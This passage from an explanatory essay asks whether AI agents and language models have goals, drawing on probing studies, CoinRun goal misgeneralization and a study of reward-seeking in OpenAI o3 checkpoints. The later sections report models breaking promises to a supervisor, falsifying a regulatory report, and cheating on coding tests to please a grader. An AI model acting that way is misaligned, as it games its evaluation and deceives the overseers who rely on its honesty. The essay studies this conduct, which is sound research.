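3. They edited the network's activations to see whether a different plan led to different moves.

The smallest probes had only 160 parameters and read the activations for one square at a time, so they could do little route-finding themselves. They still did far better than probes that read the board directly. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the network replaced a short route that could not work with a longer one. It extended paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, working on several at once, much like a planning method called bidirectional search. Editing the plans steered the agent, and the plans appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computing time.

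This is good evidence of a plan, because pushes many moves ahead can be decoded with the probes, and the interventions show that the network uses the plan. Decoding only the next move would be weaker evidence, since any activation that determines a move carries information about it. The way the network rejects impossible routes is also evidence of a search.

Bush and colleagues did not identify a state that represents the objective of getting boxes onto targets. This objective is the same in every level, so their probes had no other objective to compare it with. The network closely resembles the planner whose objective is spread through its weights. It searches and favours plans that end at targets, but nobody has isolated what makes it favour them. Researchers could look for this by training a network on levels where a signal indicates which of two kinds of target the boxes must reach. They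 could then try to change the target that the network plans for without changing the board it receives as input.

A system may not need a separate goal state. Rajcic and Søgaard cite experiments by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mouse brains encoded progress through a task, whatever the goal was. They suggest that animals can reach a goal by tracking how far they have come, without representing the goal itself. If so, researchers could fail to find a state that represents cheese in an animal that reliably gets cheese.

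### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for beliefs and plans in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through their grids. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was open, a wall, the model's own position or the goal. Before the model started to reason in writing, a non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids. The decoded maps were blurred: they marked several squares around the true goal as goals and left out many walls. Even on 15-by-15 grids, the most likely goal square was on average less than two steps from the real one.

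Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs, not a lack of goal-directedness, explain many of the failures. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the wrong moves would be right in an unrelated map. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move will often be right in an inaccurate map by chance.

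The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. About 87% of the moves were optimal in the real grid, compared with 82.5% in the decoded one. This suggests that the probes missed some of the information the model was using. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible locations for the model and the goal, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but this change makes a match easier for any map.

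Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model began reasoning and 66.5% after it finished. The probe predicted long sequences better from the activations before reasoning, getting the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.1%, but this is easy to beat because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares. After reasoning, the activations also carried less readable information about the map, perhaps because the model had moved on to choosing its next step.

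These results meet Harding's information criterion for a rough map and the start of a plan, but they do not meet the use criterion. When Arghal and colleagues changed activations in a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked, the model's moves stayed the same. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this test does not show which states the model relies on.

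Millière and Buckner describe a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They report that changing the model's internal record of one square changed its next move to one that was legal on the altered board. The model uses its record of the board, but there is no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a way to win.

The probes in the grid study decoded where the goal square was, which is a fact about the grid, and what the model would do, but none decoded a goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model moved towards useless keys because its training text associates keys with progress in games. To test this, they would need to find an internal state that makes the model move towards keys, and show that removing it stops the detours without removing the model's information about where the keys are.

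### Can internals show an attitude without behaviour?

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards something that could be true, such as "the cheese is on the left". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes reading such attitudes from a system's internal states. According to Millière and Buckner, Chalmers is interested in "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not share every feature of human belief and desire. Researchers can therefore look for states that work like goals without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

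According to Chalmers, current probes usually find concepts such as "cat", and finding a whole proposition such as "the cat sat on the mat" takes more work. Correlations between activations and facts are easy to find, so a successful probe does not guarantee that the network represents the fact. Researchers also have to train a separate probe for each proposition, which rules out what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes that could include ones nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal the developers did not expect.

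*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that language models have internal representations of the world, but that these are not enough for beliefs and desires, because nearly every theory also requires stable dispositions to act. On Robert Stalnaker's account, for example, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A system could therefore represent the world accurately but behave too erratically to have desires.

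Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action inconclusive. Coding agents break a task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But their goals come from the user's instructions, many start each session with no memory of the last, and several stages of training pull their behaviour in different directions. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change what a model does. They think this instability may be the most serious objection to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. They expect the question to be easier to settle on the view that attitudes are internal states, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but only limited evidence about its behaviour.

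Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that such access may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide what the lawyer writes and fit with the lawyer's other assumptions. They differ when circumstances change, because belief responds to evidence while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe that finds "the client is innocent" in a single setting cannot distinguish belief from acceptance.

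Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, one rhyme can be the leading candidate while another still influences the line. The philosopher Williams takes this as a sign that the model is not committed to the first rhyme in the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede answer that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a good alternative open. Deciding between these readings would require seeing what the model does when its first choice becomes unavailable. Friedman and Duede propose studying models across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and amounts of earlier text, before looking inside. They compare looking inside first to trying to discover bird flight by examining a single feather.

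Probes for truth illustrate the problem. Millière and Buckner report that some probes trained on simple true and false statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had learned something that usually accompanies truth. Testing across contexts exposed the mistake, as Friedman and Duede would expect, although these tests gave the probes new inputs and did not require the model to act.

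The maze experiments also support part of Friedman and Duede's argument. We cannot tell from the cheese channels alone whether an edit changes a belief or a goal, and the best evidence is how the network behaves when the false signal is far from the corner. But behaviour is not enough either, because the two thermostats do the same thing at every temperature, and a cheese-loving mouse can behave exactly like an anti-rational one that hates cheese. Their objection is strongest against probes used in a single setting and much weaker against experiments that change an internal state and then observe the system in many situations, as Bush and colleagues began to do. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals may produce important results, but doubt that it can be the largest part of the explanation.

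### The network or the character

Even a state that passed every test might represent someone else's goal rather than the network's. Language models learn from text by many authors with different beliefs and aims, so to predict the next word, a model has to infer what kind of author wrote the text.

Andreas shows how this can happen with a small artificial encyclopedia. Type-A authors believe one set of statements, type-B authors believe another, and type-O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling the authors. A linear probe identified the author's type from the network's state at the fifth word with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type-A articles, it produced type-A statements 89% of the time.

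The network has a state that carries information about an author's beliefs and controls what it writes, but the network does not hold type-A beliefs, since it may write its next article as type B. Andreas concludes that beliefs in such a model exist only for the individual authors it imitates, and that the same can apply to desires and intentions. For example, a network that an OpenAI team trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was being positive or negative. Setting that unit to a fixed value changed the attitude of the reviews the network wrote. The unit represents what a reviewer wants to express, and the network would produce reviews with the opposite attitude just as readily.

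Representing a goal is therefore different from having one. A model that writes a story about a thief and a detective may represent both characters' aims, and each aim affects what its character says, but neither has to affect what the model does after the story ends.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation apply first to the language model, and questions about action to the chatbot that companies build from it. They also consider treating each conversation as a separate agent. On this view, the agent playing chess in one conversation has the goal of winning, while the agent writing poetry in another has no goals about chess. This explains why behaviour can be coherent within a conversation and vary between conversations. But the more finely we divide the agents, the less we can infer from one agent's goal about the next conversation.

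Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether a network is an optimizer depends on what it computes. They stress that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a search, not a smaller agent inside it. If a model playing a chess character compares moves by how likely they are to win, the network is an optimizer while it does so, whether we attribute the goal of winning to the character or to the network. If the model only predicts what a strong player would write, without comparing moves, the character may have a goal, but the network does not search for ways to achieve it.

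A goal that belongs to the network should affect its behaviour whichever character it is producing. Goldstein and Levinstein mention one possible goal of this kind, a stable aim of pleasing the user that would explain all of a chatbot's varied answers. By itself, this explanation is too flexible, because almost any polite answer could count as an attempt to please. If researchers found a state that tracked what the user wants to hear, they could test the explanation by checking whether changing that state altered the answers of a chess player, a poet and a programmer in the same way. If each character needed a different edit, the aim would more plausibly belong to the characters than to the network.

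## Goals that agree in training and differ elsewhere

Suppose one chatbot aims to please its users and another aims to help them. Both give the same answers as long as helpful answers are the ones that please. If the two aims never conflict during training, we can't tell from the rewards which one a chatbot has learned. Like addition and quaddition, they differ only in other cases, but an experimenter can often create such a case and test the system in it. Researchers have done this with video games and, more recently, language models.

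### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a network to play the game. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves.

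The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when a system acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it seems to be pursuing something else. The designers had chosen the right reward, since it depended only on the coin.

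A system can earn little reward because it pursues the wrong goal or because its skills fail. To tell these cases apart, Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices, which gives the probability that a policy is an agent. In a small grid, the probability was 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to the place where the goal had been in training. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

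How often an agent gets the coin is poor evidence of whether the coin is its goal. In a repeat of the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also kept moving to the right after passing the coin.

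Varying the coin's position during training changed the result. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues scattered the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent learned to go for coins anywhere. But in a similar experiment with cheese in a maze, the agent kept heading for the top-right corner until the cheese was scattered over quite a large region during training.

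Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks often learn a substitute for the intended goal because the substitute is easier to learn. It may depend on simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress. For example, an agent can move right at almost every step but reaches the coin only once. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

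### Going right or reaching the wall

"Go right" was not the only substitute that fitted. The agent might have been looking for the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable:

| Possible goal | Coin in the middle of the level | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes wherever the coin is |
| Reach the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
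| Go right | Runs past the coin | Carries on through the wall |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and carried on through it every time.

The network's reward estimates suggested a different goal. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and it did not clearly change when a coin was visible. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

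In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. It had learned to follow colour more than shape. The training reward fit "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" equally well, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

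A substitute goal can also begin as a means to the intended goal. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons at the top of the screen, which showed how many keys it had.

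### Prediction, explanation and fact

These experiments raise three separate questions about an agent:

- **What will it do?** The CoinRun network's weights determined that it would run past a coin in the middle of a level before anyone had tried it. A researcher can find this out by running the network, without mentioning goals.
- **Which goal best explains what it does?** "Go right" explains the agent's behaviour better than "get the coin" or "reach the wall", because it correctly predicts both tests. This judgement is relative to the alternatives that someone has thought of and tested.
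- **Is there a fact that makes one description correct?** Someone could maintain that the agent wants the coin but wrongly believes that coins are always at the far right. This description predicts the same run past the coin.

The last case also involves dividing one policy into a goal and a way of pursuing it. Evidence from inside the network could help decide between the descriptions. If the network had a state that tracked the coin's location, and correcting that state made the agent turn back, the agent would seem to want the coin and to have been wrong about where it was. If the agent kept going right whatever the state indicated, "go right" would be the better description. But the network may have no state that works like a belief about the coin, and then there may be no fact that makes either description correct.

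Someone deciding whether to use a system mainly needs to know what it will do. They cannot test it in every situation beforehand, so they need an explanation of its behavior that also holds in new ones. Whether a failure comes from a false belief or a wrong goal matters in practice when someone wants to repair the system, because correcting a belief will not help if the goal is wrong.

### Finer and coarser goals

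Even after an experiment has ruled out "go right", many versions of "get the coin" remain. The agent might be seeking coins, round yellow objects, or whatever ends the episode. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a goal as a state of the world that satisfies a list of propositions p₁, …, pₙ, so adding another proposition, pₙ₊₁, gives a more specific goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want it now or be content to eat it later. It also isn't clear whether owning the legal rights to the cheese would count as obtaining it. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that we cannot generally tell such goals apart without precise definitions, which would be impractical outside toy examples.

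Experiments can distinguish many such pairs of goals. To test whether the mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, we can swap it for another piece and see whether the mouse still goes to the replacement. But each test excludes only some of the alternatives, and we can always add a condition to the goal that no test has covered. A more specific goal can also fit the mouse's record only because nothing has tested it. If the mouse has only ever eaten cheddar, "get cheddar" fits its record as well as "get cheese" does, and will continue to until someone offers the mouse a different cheese.

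The more specific description of an agent's goal is not always the right one. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, "get coins in the rightmost fifth of the level" fitted all of training, but the agent also went for coins elsewhere. In the original experiment, the broader description, "get the coin", failed. We therefore can't rely on always choosing the more cautious description, or always choosing the simpler one, to identify the goal in advance.

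How precisely we need to describe a system's goal depends on how we will use the description. If two goals lead to the same actions in every situation the system could meet, choosing between them doesn't affect our predictions. If they lead to different actions in a situation that is likely to arise, a description that fits both is incomplete until someone tests that situation. The system may also act erratically there. Its weights still determine what it does, but there may be no version of the goal that explains its actions. We could then say that the system has the goal of getting coins, even though there is no fact about which of two strange objects it would count as a coin.

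### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from the same kind of problem. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he argues that we can never know whether a language model has learned a misaligned interpretation of its goals until after it misbehaves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before a model misbehaves, we have only finitely many observations of it, whether of its outputs or of its internal states.
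2. Infinitely many functions fit those observations. Some do what we want in every case, while others differ only in cases we have not observed.
3. Observations that fit both kinds of function cannot show which kind the model has learned.
4. So no test can show that a model is aligned, and passing tests gives at best an illusion of safety.

In Live Science's *If any AI became 'misaligned' then the system would hide it*, Arvan adds that giving a model aligned goals, such as doing what human beings prefer, would not help. The model could learn a deviant interpretation of those goals too, just as Jones's "carry" could have a deviant meaning. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what Jones means. Arvan argues instead that we cannot know in time what the model has learned, which allows that there is a fact about it.

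One reply is that the third step fails because two hypotheses can fit the same observations without being equally likely. Every loaf of bread so far is compatible with the hypothesis that bread will become poisonous tomorrow, but we still have good reason to expect it to be safe. If Arvan's reasoning showed that we cannot know what a model will do, it would also show that we cannot know whether a bridge will hold. This reply is convincing against the claim that testing is worthless, but it doesn't establish how likely the deviant functions are. CoinRun is a reason not to assume they are unlikely, since "go right" was a deviant goal and was arguably simpler than the intended one.

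Another reply rejects the first step. People who have a model's weights have more than a sample of its behaviour, since the weights determine its response to each of the finitely many inputs it can take. But nobody can check every input to a large language model, and researchers' shorter descriptions of how it works rest on finitely many tests. Parasite features show how such a description can pass its tests and still be false. Arvan is therefore right that testing and interpretability don't currently give us certainty, but the obstacle is the size of the models and the limits of the methods rather than logic.

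Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein's later work reject an assumption Arvan makes in the second step, that an instruction has a correct interpretation which the model either learns or misses. They hold that no instruction determines its own application, whether it is given to a person or a machine. In his lectures on mathematics, Wittgenstein imagined training someone to use the formula y = x² for numbers below 100. If the teacher does not mind what the pupil does from 100 onwards, there is no rule for the pupil to break there. People usually go on in the same way because they have had similar training and belong to communities that use rules in similar ways. On this view, that shared practice determines what counts as following the rule. These philosophers therefore think we should align a machine by training it on how people use instructions, and judge it by its performance rather than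 by whether it has the right inner state.

This reply helps explain what makes an output a mistake. The agent that ran past the coin was wrong because of what the people who set the task were doing with it, so we don't have to find a standard in the weights. The reply helps less with predicting what a system will do. A community can correct a pupil who goes wrong at 100, but Arvan worries about a system whose first visible mistake comes too late to correct. Human pupils also share a biology and an upbringing that make them likely to continue as their teachers do. A network trained on the same examples may not, as the maze and coin experiments show.

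### Teaching a model what its grader wants

In reinforcement learning for language models, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Pleasing the grader and doing the task lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, just as going right and getting the coin do when the coin is always at the right end of the level.

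Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task by making the tests pass without solving the problem. If it holds back only because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward but not hacking it. Conversely, a simple game-playing network can exploit a flaw in its reward without having any concept of reward.

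To separate the two goals in a language model, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader:

1. They chose a feature of computer code that is a matter of taste, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, from a fictional world where the grader prefers one option and another authority prefers the opposite.
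3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the feature.

The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the feature, the basic measure is

R(grader wants it, other authority does not) − R(other authority wants it, grader does not).

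A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted each rate R into log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already near 0 or 1 can move only slightly closer to that limit.

It was important that the documents set two authorities against each other, because when they described only one authority's preference, models tended to infer that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The researchers also had a reason not to state the preferences in the prompt, because a model might then recognise that it was being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

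Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming problems, it identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average, which the researchers attribute to weaknesses in that model's training.

They then studied checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a run that produced versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. Conflicts without the grader showed much less change, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

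In a further test, the documents set completing a task against honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The rates of broken promises were as follows:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Difference |
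|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The difference within each row is better evidence than the rates, because both sets of documents contain a lot about honesty, and both made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before.

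Training in reward-hacking had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of two openly available models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The result for o3 may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The kind or amount of training Olmo had may not produce reward-seeking, or the method may work less well on Olmo. Either way, one training run at OpenAI is not enough to show that reinforcement learning generally makes models seek reward.

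### What varied training favours

In CoinRun, varied training helped because it included levels where going right earned no reward. Varied training may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a high reward in every training environment, so training would not penalise it even if more environments were added.

Varied training may even encourage models to track the grader. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on this strategy as reinforcement learning continues, because it scores well in many environments.

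Training in varied environments might favour general strategies over narrow habits. Suppose a model gets 10,000 training attempts. In a single environment, a habit that works only there can earn a reward on all of them. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such habit is useful on only 100. A strategy that works everywhere can earn a reward on all 10,000, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, but so is working out what the user wants and doing it. On this reasoning, varied training should favour reward-seeking over narrow habits, but should favour it over doing what the user wants only where the grader rewards something else.

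This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by measuring the pressures involved. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for describing and measuring the training pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a trait can spread even though the reward never mentions it. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait goes together with success. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts involve thinking about the grader, and that these earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.52. If training made each attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involve thinking about the grader would become

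0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.23.

In an experiment with a simple policy stored as a table, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, as the equation predicts. A trait that no action displayed could not change in frequency, however useful it would have been.

This affects Arvan's argument in two ways. It gives a reason to think that some deviant goals are more likely than others, because training can directly strengthen only those that affect what the model does. But training also cannot directly remove a tendency that would appear only after training. In a neural network, unlike in a table, training might still change such a tendency as a side effect, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours.

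### Rivals that remain

Højmark and colleagues' experiment shows that the late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader affect what it does on these tasks. "It does what OpenAI's leadership wants" therefore does not adequately describe its behaviour there. The researchers limit the claim to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may attend to graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

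The experiment does not show why the model follows the grader. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both motives. These motives would lead to different behaviour if the model believed that a grader was still scoring its work but could no longer affect anything else it cared about. A model that valued approval for its own sake would still try to please the grader, while one that valued it only as a means would have no reason to.

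Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well. For example, one model's goal might be a high score, while another's might be for training to reinforce its current behaviour. Both would follow the grader as long as high scores lead to reinforcement. Researchers could try to tell them apart using documents that describe a grader whose scores go into a report but aren't used in training.

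There are also finer versions of the goal to distinguish. The late checkpoint might care about the particular grader in the documents, or about anything that evaluates it, including a human reviewer or a program that monitors it after release. Researchers could test each possibility with more pairs of documents, if the model's own concept of a grader matches the one the documents describe.
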